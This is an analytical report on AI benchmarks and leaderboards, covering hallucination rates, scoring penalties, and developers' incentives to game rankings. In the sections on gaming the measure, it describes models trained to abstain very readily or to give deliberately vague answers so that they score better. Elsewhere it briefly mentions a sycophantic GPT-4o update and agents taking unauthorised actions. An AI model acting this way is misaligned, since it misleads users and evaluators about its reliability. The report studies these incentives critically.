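OpenAI's hallucination rates initially rose after the ranking appeared. GPT-5.1 guessed much less than GPT-5, but OpenAI had released it the week before the benchmark came out, so the ranking can't have been the reason. The next models guessed more, partly because they reasoned for longer. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 matched GPT-5.1's accuracy and had a hallucination rate of 61%. At its highest setting, it got another 6% of the questions right and another 7% wrong. OpenAI's rate seems to have come down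 again by September, when GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with a net score of 44. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, and the third of these got 65% of the questions right, so Astra's hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%.

Anthropic made a similar change to Google's with Claude Opus 4.7, which answered about as many questions correctly as Opus 4.6 but gave about 40% fewer wrong answers. However, the hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's first and last models in the table, it rose from 48% to 73%, yet the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 24%. Fable 5.1 correctly answered many questions on which Opus 4.1 had abstained, which left fewer abstentions in the rate's denominator and pushed the rate up. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 54% of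 Opus 4.1's were right, against 74% of Fable 5.1's. A user choosing between them would be better off relying on Fable 5.1, despite its higher hallucination rate.

Most of the progress at the top of the ranking came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1's net score was 43, about 38 points higher than Opus 4.1's leading score at launch. More right answers account for 31 of those points and fewer wrong answers for the other seven.

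Regression to the mean may also explain some of the falls. Three of the five developers whose rates had fallen by April started at 87% or more, which left little room to rise, while OpenAI, whose rate rose, started near 50%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax and DeepSeek also started high and stayed there.

### The Gemini 4 models and the new questions

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, but Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

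According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates in December 2026, both at 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50% on the old questions. The change in questions is unlikely to explain much of that difference, because other leading models still had rates far above 4% on the new ones. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest net score, got 79% of the new questions right and about 12% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 57%.

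Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is more reliable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon scores at most 64, the third-place score. With a nine-point penalty, which would suit work where mistakes are very harmful, Fable 5.2 would score about −29. Carbon would score at least 24, even if it got only 45% of the questions right.

Artificial Analysis has also changed the model that grades the answers more than once. When it did so in August, most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, according to its announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Small differences between hallucination rates still mean little. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, for instance, gives Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 88% on release, against 91% in March. (The same article gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 81%, apparently by confusing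 it with GPT-5. GPT-5.1 scored above zero, and no model at launch was accurate enough to do that with a rate so high.) But regrading can't account for falls of 40 points or more.

### How much the ranking rewards abstaining

The Intelligence Index doesn't use the net score. It counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with accuracy worth twice as much. In June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy made up 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination 4%. Since September the weights have been 10% and 5%. A model's contribution to its index, out of a possible 15 points, is now

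$$10 \times \text{accuracy} + 5 \times (1 - \text{hallucination rate})$$

The table applies this formula to some of the models above and to an imaginary model that never answers.

| Model | Net score | Points towards the index |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on every question | 0 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | −35 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 6.4 |
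| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 8.1 |

At these weights, GLM-5 gains 2.6 points over GLM-4.7, although it has slightly less factual knowledge. That gain is meaningful when the leading models' scores are close. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.

The reward for reducing hallucinations is small, though, compared with what a developer can gain from better performance elsewhere. Artificial Analysis credited Argon's gains to "lower hallucinations and stronger agentic capabilities". Argon was 23 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index, and eliminating hallucinations would have added only about 2.5 points. A company that cared only about its index score would work on hallucinations but would probably put more effort into agents.

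A low hallucination rate also brings publicity. Carbon took first place on the whole index in October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and on AA-Omniscience as well. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described it as "also the least likely to hallucinate". A company can use such coverage to win customers, whether or not it aimed for a low rate.

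### Other reasons to cut hallucinations

The timing is consistent with developers responding to the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and Xiaomi's improved model all appeared within four months of the benchmark's launch, long enough to change a model's post-training. But customers were also pressing for models that admit ignorance, and law firms had reason to want them whatever the leaderboards rewarded. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions after lawyers cited 15 cases that did not exist.

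Developers had also been working on the problem before the benchmark existed. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked for OpenAI, published their argument for error penalties two months before Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that used one. Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 4, which had a hallucination rate of 29% with reasoning switched on, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a rate of 26%, so it didn't need this ranking to build models that abstained. Better training methods are another possible cause, since several research groups have shown that rewarding abstention during training makes models abstain more.

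Developers seem to take this kind of scoring seriously. The net score Anthropic used in 2026 awards the same points as AA-Omniscience. Anthropic may have followed Artificial Analysis, but the idea of penalising wrong answers is much older than either company.

These causes are hard to separate because every developer faced the benchmark from the same day, which leaves no comparison group. The differences between developers are still evidence against a strong, uniform effect. After the penalty entered a prominent index, OpenAI released several models that guessed more than GPT-5.1. DeepSeek and MiniMax made no lasting improvement. Google, Anthropic, xAI, Z.ai and Xiaomi may have changed their models in response to the ranking or for their customers.

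A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience also may not carry over to ordinary conversations, because the prompt, like an open rubric, includes an instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong. If Gemini 4 Carbon abstained almost as often without that instruction, Google would have made a more honest model in general.

### How to game the new measure

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate while knowing little if it abstains on nearly every question it can't answer. Other models of about this size had accuracies of 3% to 7% in March. A model that knows very little ought to abstain on most hard questions, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of gaming. But a buyer who chose a model by its hallucination rate alone could end up with one that hardly ever answers.

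The net score partly solves this, because a cautious model can reach the top only if it also answers many questions correctly. Suppose a small model gets 5% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 1%. It is wrong on about 1% of all questions, so its net score is about 4, far below GPT-6 Astra's 44 in the same month.

Penalising wrong answers worked less well when every model was weak. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. They reply that no model did this, and that even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. Never answering becomes less advantageous as the top scores rise, but it still beats being wrong more often than right.

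The index is easier to exploit than the net score. A model that answers no questions earns 5 of the 15 points, the same as one that answers every question and gets half of them right. No developer would make its model abstain on everything, because the model would fail the rest of the index, but a developer could train it to abstain very readily on short factual questions.

The formula can even lower a model's index when the model improves. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and abstains or gives partial answers on 9%. Suppose Anthropic trained it to answer another 1% of the questions correctly, all of them ones on which it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 of a point to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), subtracting 0.14. The index would fall slightly, although the model would make no new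 mistakes. Its net score would rise by a point, so using the net score in the index would remove this problem.

Models can also avoid the penalty by giving partial answers, which count as neither right nor wrong. A model that is unsure of a figure may therefore score better by rounding it than by giving an exact number. A rounded figure is sometimes the more honest answer, but a developer could also train a model to be vague to raise its score.

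Training on the published questions would be a cruder way to raise scores. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the questions it was about to publish with their scores on those it was keeping private. The average difference was only 0.2 points. This gives later audits a baseline. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on them. The result doesn't prove that developers avoided training on the benchmark, because the new public questions had not been public before.

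### Other rankings of honesty

Artificial Analysis has begun to penalise false statements in other tests too. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, AI agents carry out 120 tasks, such as drafting memos. Work that contains a material hallucination now gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is a much harsher penalty than deducting a point. Artificial Analysis also ranks models used to make decisions about documents, with an index that includes an adapted version of AA-Omniscience and multiple-choice questions that a model may decline to answer.

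These tests mostly concern facts. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a broader evaluation of 37 alignment behaviours, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The evaluation tests models in hostile conversations of several turns, because earlier research found that persistent attacks succeed more often than single prompts. A model that admits ignorance once may still invent an answer when the user insists. AA-Omniscience would not detect this, because models answer each question only once.

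Arena's Alignment Index relies on real use instead of prepared questions. Its first edition covered 27 models and about 90,000 sessions in which AI agents worked for users. It counts failures that no quiz about facts could detect, such as unauthorised actions.

It is too early to look for any effect on the models. Developers had probably finished much of the work on their October and November releases before Arena published its first results, and there are no earlier scores under the same rules. A fair test would need at least one new generation of models from several of the developers in the first edition.

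## What developers and researchers say, and which results they publish

Scores alone can't show why a developer changed its models. The people who build and choose models can explain some of their reasons, and the results companies publish or leave out offer another clue.

### Using leaderboards without trusting them

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*, recruiting them through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Five were doctoral students, two were postdocs and one was a master's student. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that language models came from, and the rest worked on human-computer interaction, systems and privacy, or another area. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and one person analysed all the transcripts.

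Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them for rough decisions. One participant called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". The study's own counts are less tidy:

| What participants said | Number out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Preferred leaderboards based on votes to fixed benchmarks | 8 |
| Chose models mainly on other people's recommendations | 7 |
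| Knew that companies could game benchmarks | 7 |
| Were sceptical of rankings but pragmatic about using them | 6 |
| Had known little or nothing about leaderboards | 5 |
| Used leaderboards to narrow their choices | 3 |
| Felt pressure to compare their work with the top models | 3 |

The paradox probably applies to about three of the eight participants, because the others hardly knew that leaderboards existed and can't have relied on them much. The unanimous preference for votes is also weaker than it looks, because the interviewer showed participants examples of both kinds of leaderboard, and some were judging them for the first time.

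The law school deans who criticised US News still acted on its ranking, partly because applicants, trustees and alumni did. The three NLP researchers described a similar pressure, saying that reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the best models. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure, and one of them was content with a model that was "not the best, but enough". In this small sample, people's responses to rankings seem to have depended more on whether their reviewers cared about the rankings than on whether they trusted the rankings themselves. But most of these people used models in their research, and a company selling a model may behave differently.

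### How a record score came to count as progress

Reviewers' interest in top scores goes back to a real problem that arose when laboratories didn't share tests. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history around 1960, when each laboratory tested its handwriting-recognition method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and tested other teams' methods on them. One method was 78.4% accurate according to its inventors, but only 19.6% accurate on the shared data. Highleyman warned that the dataset was incomplete and should be only a temporary standard, but other laboratories adopted it because it was available.

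In the 1980s benchmarks became a way to win back funding. AI had lost much of its support in the 1970s, after critics such as John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its researchers to "mad inventors". Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, introduced a system in which every team worked on the same task with the same data and a neutral government institute scored the results. Sponsors could now see progress without trusting the researchers' accounts. The researchers disliked this at first, and one complaint was that it felt like "being in first grade again". But according to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021), people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

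This resembles Sauder and Espeland's finding that law school administrators came to judge themselves by the ranking. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who called these cycles of training and testing "addictive". Another, more ordinary explanation is that hourly scores helped researchers find out quickly which changes worked, and would have done so even if nobody had published the scores.

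Campolo suggests that benchmarks shaped the idea of progress in two ways. A shared benchmark reduced conflict, because people who disagreed about theory could at least agree on which system scored higher. Progress also came to mean a series of small improvements instead of movement towards a stated goal, because each new result only had to beat the state of the art. When scores approached the maximum, researchers built a harder benchmark. These are hypotheses from a short commentary, not findings from fieldwork.

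Orr and Kang cite an ethnography by Jaton, who worked with a team building a new image dataset. They add that even the makers of better datasets often have to present them alongside the established ones, because the field recognises those.

A system can achieve a record score without being useful in a product. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. The team that succeeded in 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

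Researchers still disagree about whether this culture has been good for the field. *Position* (2026) argues that it favours marginal gains over ideas, and cites a description of benchmarking as an "epistemic monoculture". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is more favourable. By the usual rules of statistics, letting everyone reuse a public test set should have made its results unreliable, but benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", most visibly in the rapid progress of the 2010s.

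### What people in industry say

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight of whom worked on products, for *More than Marketing?* (2024). The interviewees gave conflicting accounts of how much benchmarks matter. A software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, though people did make small changes to code. A research scientist on a product team described late nights before a release when results were disappointing and colleagues tried to "slip in another checkpoint" (a different saved version of the model). An engineer in research said that a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project.

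These accounts are consistent if developers use benchmarks mainly to rule models out. Hardy and colleagues found that a low score was more likely to stop a model's release than a high score was to secure it. But the scientist who described the late nights was building safety benchmarks around the company's own policy, so those nights may have had nothing to do with a public leaderboard.

Some people have put their names to criticism of the pursuit of scores. Kenneth Church, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Valia Kordoni of Humboldt University argued in *Emerging Trends* (*Natural Language Engineering*, January 2022) that chasing state-of-the-art numbers crowds out more promising work and encourages unrealistic expectations. They were writing about research papers, not about how Baidu chose its goals. OpenAI went further when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores,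 but it was rejecting a faulty test rather than the practice of competing on tests, since it recommended another coding benchmark in its place.

Other statements suggest that scores do guide development. Kalai and colleagues claimed in *Nature* that developers optimise for them throughout, but gave no examples. Yann LeCun's account of how Meta tested Llama 4 also suggests this, but he was leaving Meta and may have had a grudge.

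None of these people describes a company that made a leaderboard position its target, or one that considered doing so and refused.

### Which results developers publish

Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 records which of 18 well-known benchmarks the developers of seven leading models published results for. Nine test capability, including GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. The other nine test what the AI Index calls responsible AI, which covers honesty, safety and fairness. The counts below come from the AI Index's two charts.

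| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Of the nine responsible AI benchmarks, only SimpleQA measures whether a model's factual statements are true, and only BBQ measures bias. Most of the others concern safety, such as whether a model helps with dangerous requests. At most two of the seven developers can have reported SimpleQA, and at most two BBQ, because only three reported any of the nine benchmarks and OpenAI's single result was for StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. At least four of the nine capability entries include benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues found to give no credit for abstaining. A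 buyer comparing launch announcements would therefore learn very little about how often models guess instead of abstaining, though a good deal about how often they are right.

A developer may have tested a subject even if the table shows no result for it. Stanford HAI points out that companies run internal safety tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some publish results from safety tests outside these 18 benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), for example, examined developers' published tests of chemical and biological risks and found that the reporting varied considerably between companies.

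*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored a broader sample of 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail each gave on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, but not honesty. Reports from industry averaged 0.56. Across all types of developer, the average fell from 1.0 in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third. The trend is rough because some quarters included only a few models.

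Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at for-profit companies. One of the five said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

*GardenBench* (2026) warns that developers could also make their models look better by leaving out disappointing capability results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of this, or of heavy training for particular benchmarks, by comparing benchmarks that at least one leading lab had publicly reported with benchmarks that none had. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, on the paper's own scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence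 against large, general inflation of scores. It is weaker evidence about any one company, because a benchmark counted as reported even if only one lab had ever reported it, so a developer that published only its best results could easily go unnoticed.

### Why the lists look alike

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies. It assumes that the developers chose them independently, but they probably didn't, because a company that wants to claim it has overtaken a rival needs a result on the same test. Google's first Gemini report covered more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result on 30 of them. Orr and Kang expected later developers to use the same benchmarks so that they could claim to have overtaken Gemini.

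A developer may copy a rival's list of benchmarks for a sensible reason, simply to make a comparison possible. The organisations DiMaggio and Powell described copy successful rivals because they don't know what works. Professional habit also encourages developers to use the same benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls beating the state of the art the "iron rule" of machine learning, and an AI team leader told Hardy and colleagues that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published".

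Customer demand is a less convincing explanation for these benchmarks. Many of the product staff Hardy and colleagues interviewed found public benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, and some built their own. One chief technology officer said no benchmark covered the kinds of data the company's customers cared about. Seven of the eight researchers in *The Trust Paradox* wanted leaderboards to show what models cost, and some participants asked for hallucination rates. Customers may still like to see a familiar number in an announcement, even if they test the model themselves before buying.

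Convenience explains part of the pattern. A benchmark with a fixed answer key is easy to run, whereas fairness depends heavily on context, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic. But SimpleQA is no harder to run than most of the capability benchmarks, so convenience can't explain why at least five of the seven developers left it out. They may have thought it outdated, preferred a test of their own, or feared the comparison, since a company that publishes its rate of wrong answers can look worse than a rival that doesn't.

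Knowing when each developer adopted a benchmark would help to separate these explanations. The most likely cause would be imitation if developers usually added a benchmark soon after a rival announced a record on it, or demand if they added it after large customers started asking for it.

### What a study inside an AI company could add

Espeland and Sauder interviewed people whose own law schools were in the ranking, and none of these three interview studies is comparable. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed academic researchers, and Hardy and colleagues spread 19 interviews across research, products and policy. Reuel and colleagues spoke to people at AI companies, but about social impact. In a comparable study, researchers would interview the staff who choose training data, tune models and approve releases at several companies, and ask them about particular decisions. Internal records of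 targets and rejected versions would strengthen the evidence, because people's memories of why they did something are unreliable.

Even with this access, researchers would struggle to know what a company would have done without the leaderboard. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for simulating AI developers, evaluators and customers instead. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of how real companies behave.

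Release reports are a poor substitute for interviews. *The novelty exposed* (2026) checked 40 reports on open-weight models for five kinds of evidence that their claimed innovations had helped, and 24 of the reports contained none. Readers who can't tell which change improved a model are unlikely to learn whether the developer made that change for the sake of a leaderboard.

Public statements are most useful as evidence when they are specific and embarrassing to the company, as OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update was. They can show that something happened at least once, but not how common it is, because companies choose what to disclose. General criticism of leaderboards is much weaker evidence, since a company can criticise a ranking and still try to rise in it, as the law schools did.

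## Rules that could change developers' incentives, and what has been tried

Benchmark operators have the most direct control over what a leaderboard rewards, because they choose the questions and write the scoring rules. Developers decide which results to publish, while buyers and governments can require particular results before they sign a contract or allow a release. Most of the proposed rules would correct only one distortion, and a determined company could get around nearly all of them.

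### Changing the scoring and the weights

Deducting points for wrong answers removes the reward for guessing. Artificial Analysis has done this since November 2025, with uneven results. Under a related proposal, called open rubrics, each question would state the deduction. Deducting points costs an operator little money, but it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. It also lowers the ranking of developers whose models guess most, which is awkward for an operator that sells them services. Those developers can regain some points without making their models more reliable, for example by having them give answers too vague to mark wrong.

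Some prominent benchmarks still give a model no credit for admitting that it can't solve a problem. In FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing. The instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* require a model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. Guesses rarely succeed on problems this hard, so they probably don't distort the scores much. But a developer gains nothing on this benchmark by teaching its model to report that it is stuck.

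Operators can also let readers set the weights. *Contexts* describes the Law School Ranking Game, a tool by the law professor Jeffrey Stake in which applicants decide how much each criterion counts. A similar tool would suit AI indexes, because modest changes in weights can reverse the order of models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get almost the same number of points from AA-Omniscience in the Artificial Analysis index. If the weights for accuracy and avoiding hallucinations were swapped, Gemini 3.1 Pro would get about 7.8 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 6.1. A developer can't tune a model to a formula that each reader chooses. But most readers would probably leave the default weights alone, and journalists would still report which model came first under them.

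### Disclosing variants and limiting tries

When a developer tests many variants and picks the best, Arena corrects for luck with fresh votes, but it still keeps the discarded variants private. If Arena published just the number of variants, readers would know how much choice the developer had. Publishing their scores would also show how much the variants differed, and so roughly how much the developer gained by choosing. Developers would have to reveal some information about products they may never release, though a delay of a few months would remove most of that drawback. Leading medical journals have had a comparable rule since 2005. They generally refuse to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to run several trials and report only the best.

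A cap on variants would reduce the advantage itself. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, a cut from 27 variants to three would reduce the top scorer's real advantage over the average variant from 38 points to 16. Developers would get less of the feedback that can improve their models, and Arena would lose income because it sells that feedback.

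Companies could easily evade both rules. A developer could pay its own raters to compare 27 variants and then submit the best three, or submit some of them through a partner. Arena would have no way of knowing. The You-Rank-We-Rank rule against near-copies has been tested by its designers only in simulations.

Developers can also pay for extra attempts. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Benchmark operators can limit this by fixing a budget, as Epoch AI does in a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A fixed budget makes scores easier to compare, but those scores can understate what a model could do with more resources.

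### Secret and rotating questions

The usual defence against memorised answers is to keep questions secret, as the operators of AA-Omniscience and Humanity's First Exam mostly do. The main cost is writing new questions. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated from job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the questions. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. In June 2026, after an audit, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Mantell and Stewart report that all the models' scores rose, but their order stayed much the same. The benchmark had therefore understated models' mathematical ability for 19 months, although its rankings were reasonably accurate.

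The questions also stop being fully secret once an operator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Regularly replacing the questions limits the damage. LiveBench, a benchmark run by a research team, adds new questions every month and publishes the old ones after use. Wohnig and colleagues accept that this slows leakage, but point out that it depends on one team's willingness to keep adding questions. Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare models tested at different times, because one month's questions may be easier than another's. Neither secrecy nor replacement stops a developer from training on thousands of similar questions.

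Some benchmarks prevent models from memorising the answers by asking questions nobody has solved. Epoch AI announced its *FrontierMath* Open Problems benchmark with 14 questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, each paired with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch removes a problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. This approach works only where a computer can check the answer, so it can't be used to test whether a model invents facts about a person's life.

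### An exam hall for models

Wohnig and colleagues propose combining several of these rules in a supervised exam modelled on the American SAT. All models would answer secret questions in the same sealed computing environment. Validators from several institutions would set the rules, replace a fixed share of the questions every round and publish the retired ones for inspection. Any team could enter by paying its computing costs, and the results would show a total score and a score for each subject. Existing public benchmarks would remain available for practice.

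Their prototype, PeerBench, works as follows. A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, then lodges a digital fingerprint of both, so that any later change would be detectable. Each registered model answers the test once. At least three randomly chosen reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. The test later retires, and PeerBench publishes it with all the answers. Until then, the test counts towards each model's average with the weight

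$$w = \max\{0,\; 0.7q + 0.3\min(2,\, r/100)\}$$

where $q$ is the average rating for quality and $r$ is the contributor's reputation. A test rated 1.5, from a contributor with a reputation of 100, has a weight of 1.35. A test rated 0.5 from a newcomer with no reputation has a weight of 0.35, so the first counts nearly four times as much.

One weakness of the formula is that a high reputation can outweigh poor reviews. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6 from reputation alone, so even a test that reviewers rated −0.5 would count, with a weight of 0.25. Contributors earn reputation by submitting many good tests, so an ally of one developer could build up a high reputation and then slip in tests that favour that developer's models. Contributors do put down a deposit, which they lose if the organisers catch them cheating. Reviewers gain standing by agreeing with other reviewers, which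 could discourage a reviewer who notices a subtle bias from reporting it.

PeerBench is also less secure than the exam it is meant to demonstrate. It queries models over the internet instead of running them in a sealed environment, so a developer could see the questions or connect a version of the model that customers can't buy.

Timing is a harder problem, because people who write questions after a model comes out can choose ones it gets wrong. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve half of all tasks. A test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would give them 100% and 0%. They make a milder version of this complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers selected questions that particular models had failed. The fairest test would be written before any of the models appeared, given to all of them on the same day and then thrown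 away. That would be expensive, and developers would have to wait for the next exam date. PeerBench instead scores new models on request, which is somewhat less fair.

None of this would stop a model from gaining by guessing, because the proposal doesn't include credit for abstaining.

The US government's standards institute, NIST (2026), launched a small testing programme called the AI Technology Evaluation in July, with three tests and results from one model. Organisations supply private datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them in a closed environment. It plans to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty and eventually to run hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, so developers are unlikely to redesign a chatbot to do well on them. But the programme shows that a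 government can host such tests, as DARPA's shared speech and language evaluations did in the 1980s.

### What developers could publish themselves

For any benchmark with fixed answers, a developer can publish the shares of questions that its model got right, got wrong and declined to answer. Readers can then apply whatever penalty for wrong answers they choose. This takes almost no extra work, since the developer has to mark the answers anyway, and OpenAI has done it for two of its models on SimpleQA.

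The commercial risk of reporting errors is greater because rivals may not report theirs. A leaderboard operator could remove this disadvantage by listing a model's accuracy only alongside its error and abstention rates.

Developers could still mislead readers by choosing a favourable benchmark, or by using a prompt that urges caution in the test but not in the product. To prevent this, they would also have to publish the prompt and say whether customers get the same version of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's official guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), already advises independent testers who adjust a test between runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Developers could keep the same kind of record for their model variants.

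### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Rules about questions and scores offer little protection if the operator depends on the companies it ranks. Wohnig and colleagues compare AI evaluation with financial markets, which rely on agencies such as Moody's. The comparison is awkward because Moody's charges the companies whose debt it rates, and generous ratings of mortgage securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. PeerBench might do the same, since Wohnig and colleagues suggest charging developers as one way to fund it.

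FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a benchmark. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write its 300 core problems. The public first learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. In January 2025, Epoch disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen both questions and solutions, though it would get only the questions for a set of 50 problems still being prepared. Epoch could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

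Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that this was a mistake, and that Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell them. The contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI, but not from telling contributors that an AI company was involved. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25% score was genuine but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

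Critics on LessWrong worried more that OpenAI would repeatedly test early versions of its models on the problems than that it would train on the answers. A company can use such scores to decide which methods to keep, so the benchmark can guide development even if no question enters the training data. One reply was that OpenAI had received the problems only a few months before announcing o3, which left little time for such testing.

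In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised the 50 reserved problems, arguing that OpenAI could simply hire mathematicians to solve them, while its rivals could not read the questions. He is right that the arrangement relied on trust. But he also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3, and Epoch published one in April 2025. It put the model's score at around 10% (Gülen, 2025). This shows that Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder. It doesn't prove that the 25% was false, because OpenAI had used far more computing power and perhaps a different version of o3, and its own published lower figure matched Epoch's.

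Privileged access has not kept OpenAI in first place. When Epoch released the corrected problems in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. OpenAI may still have gained something from its access, and Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

Epoch set different terms for Open Problems. The charity Schmidt Sciences provided a grant, and Epoch sells access to the checking programs, promising the same terms for everyone and no exclusive deals. These terms deal with unequal access better than disclosure alone, although a rich company can still afford to use the programs more often than a university.

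### What buyers and governments require

Large buyers could change incentives without a new law by asking for a model's error rate at a stated level of confidence. They would have to pay for testing, which small companies would struggle to afford. Several public projects would reduce the cost. An organisation that lends a dataset to NIST's programme gets leading models tested on its own task. ANSI (2026) describes a separate draft, which NIST issued for comment in August, that helps organisations design their own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a benchmark from Scale AI meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale also sells services to AI developers, so the government needs to watch for the same conflict of interest as at Arena.

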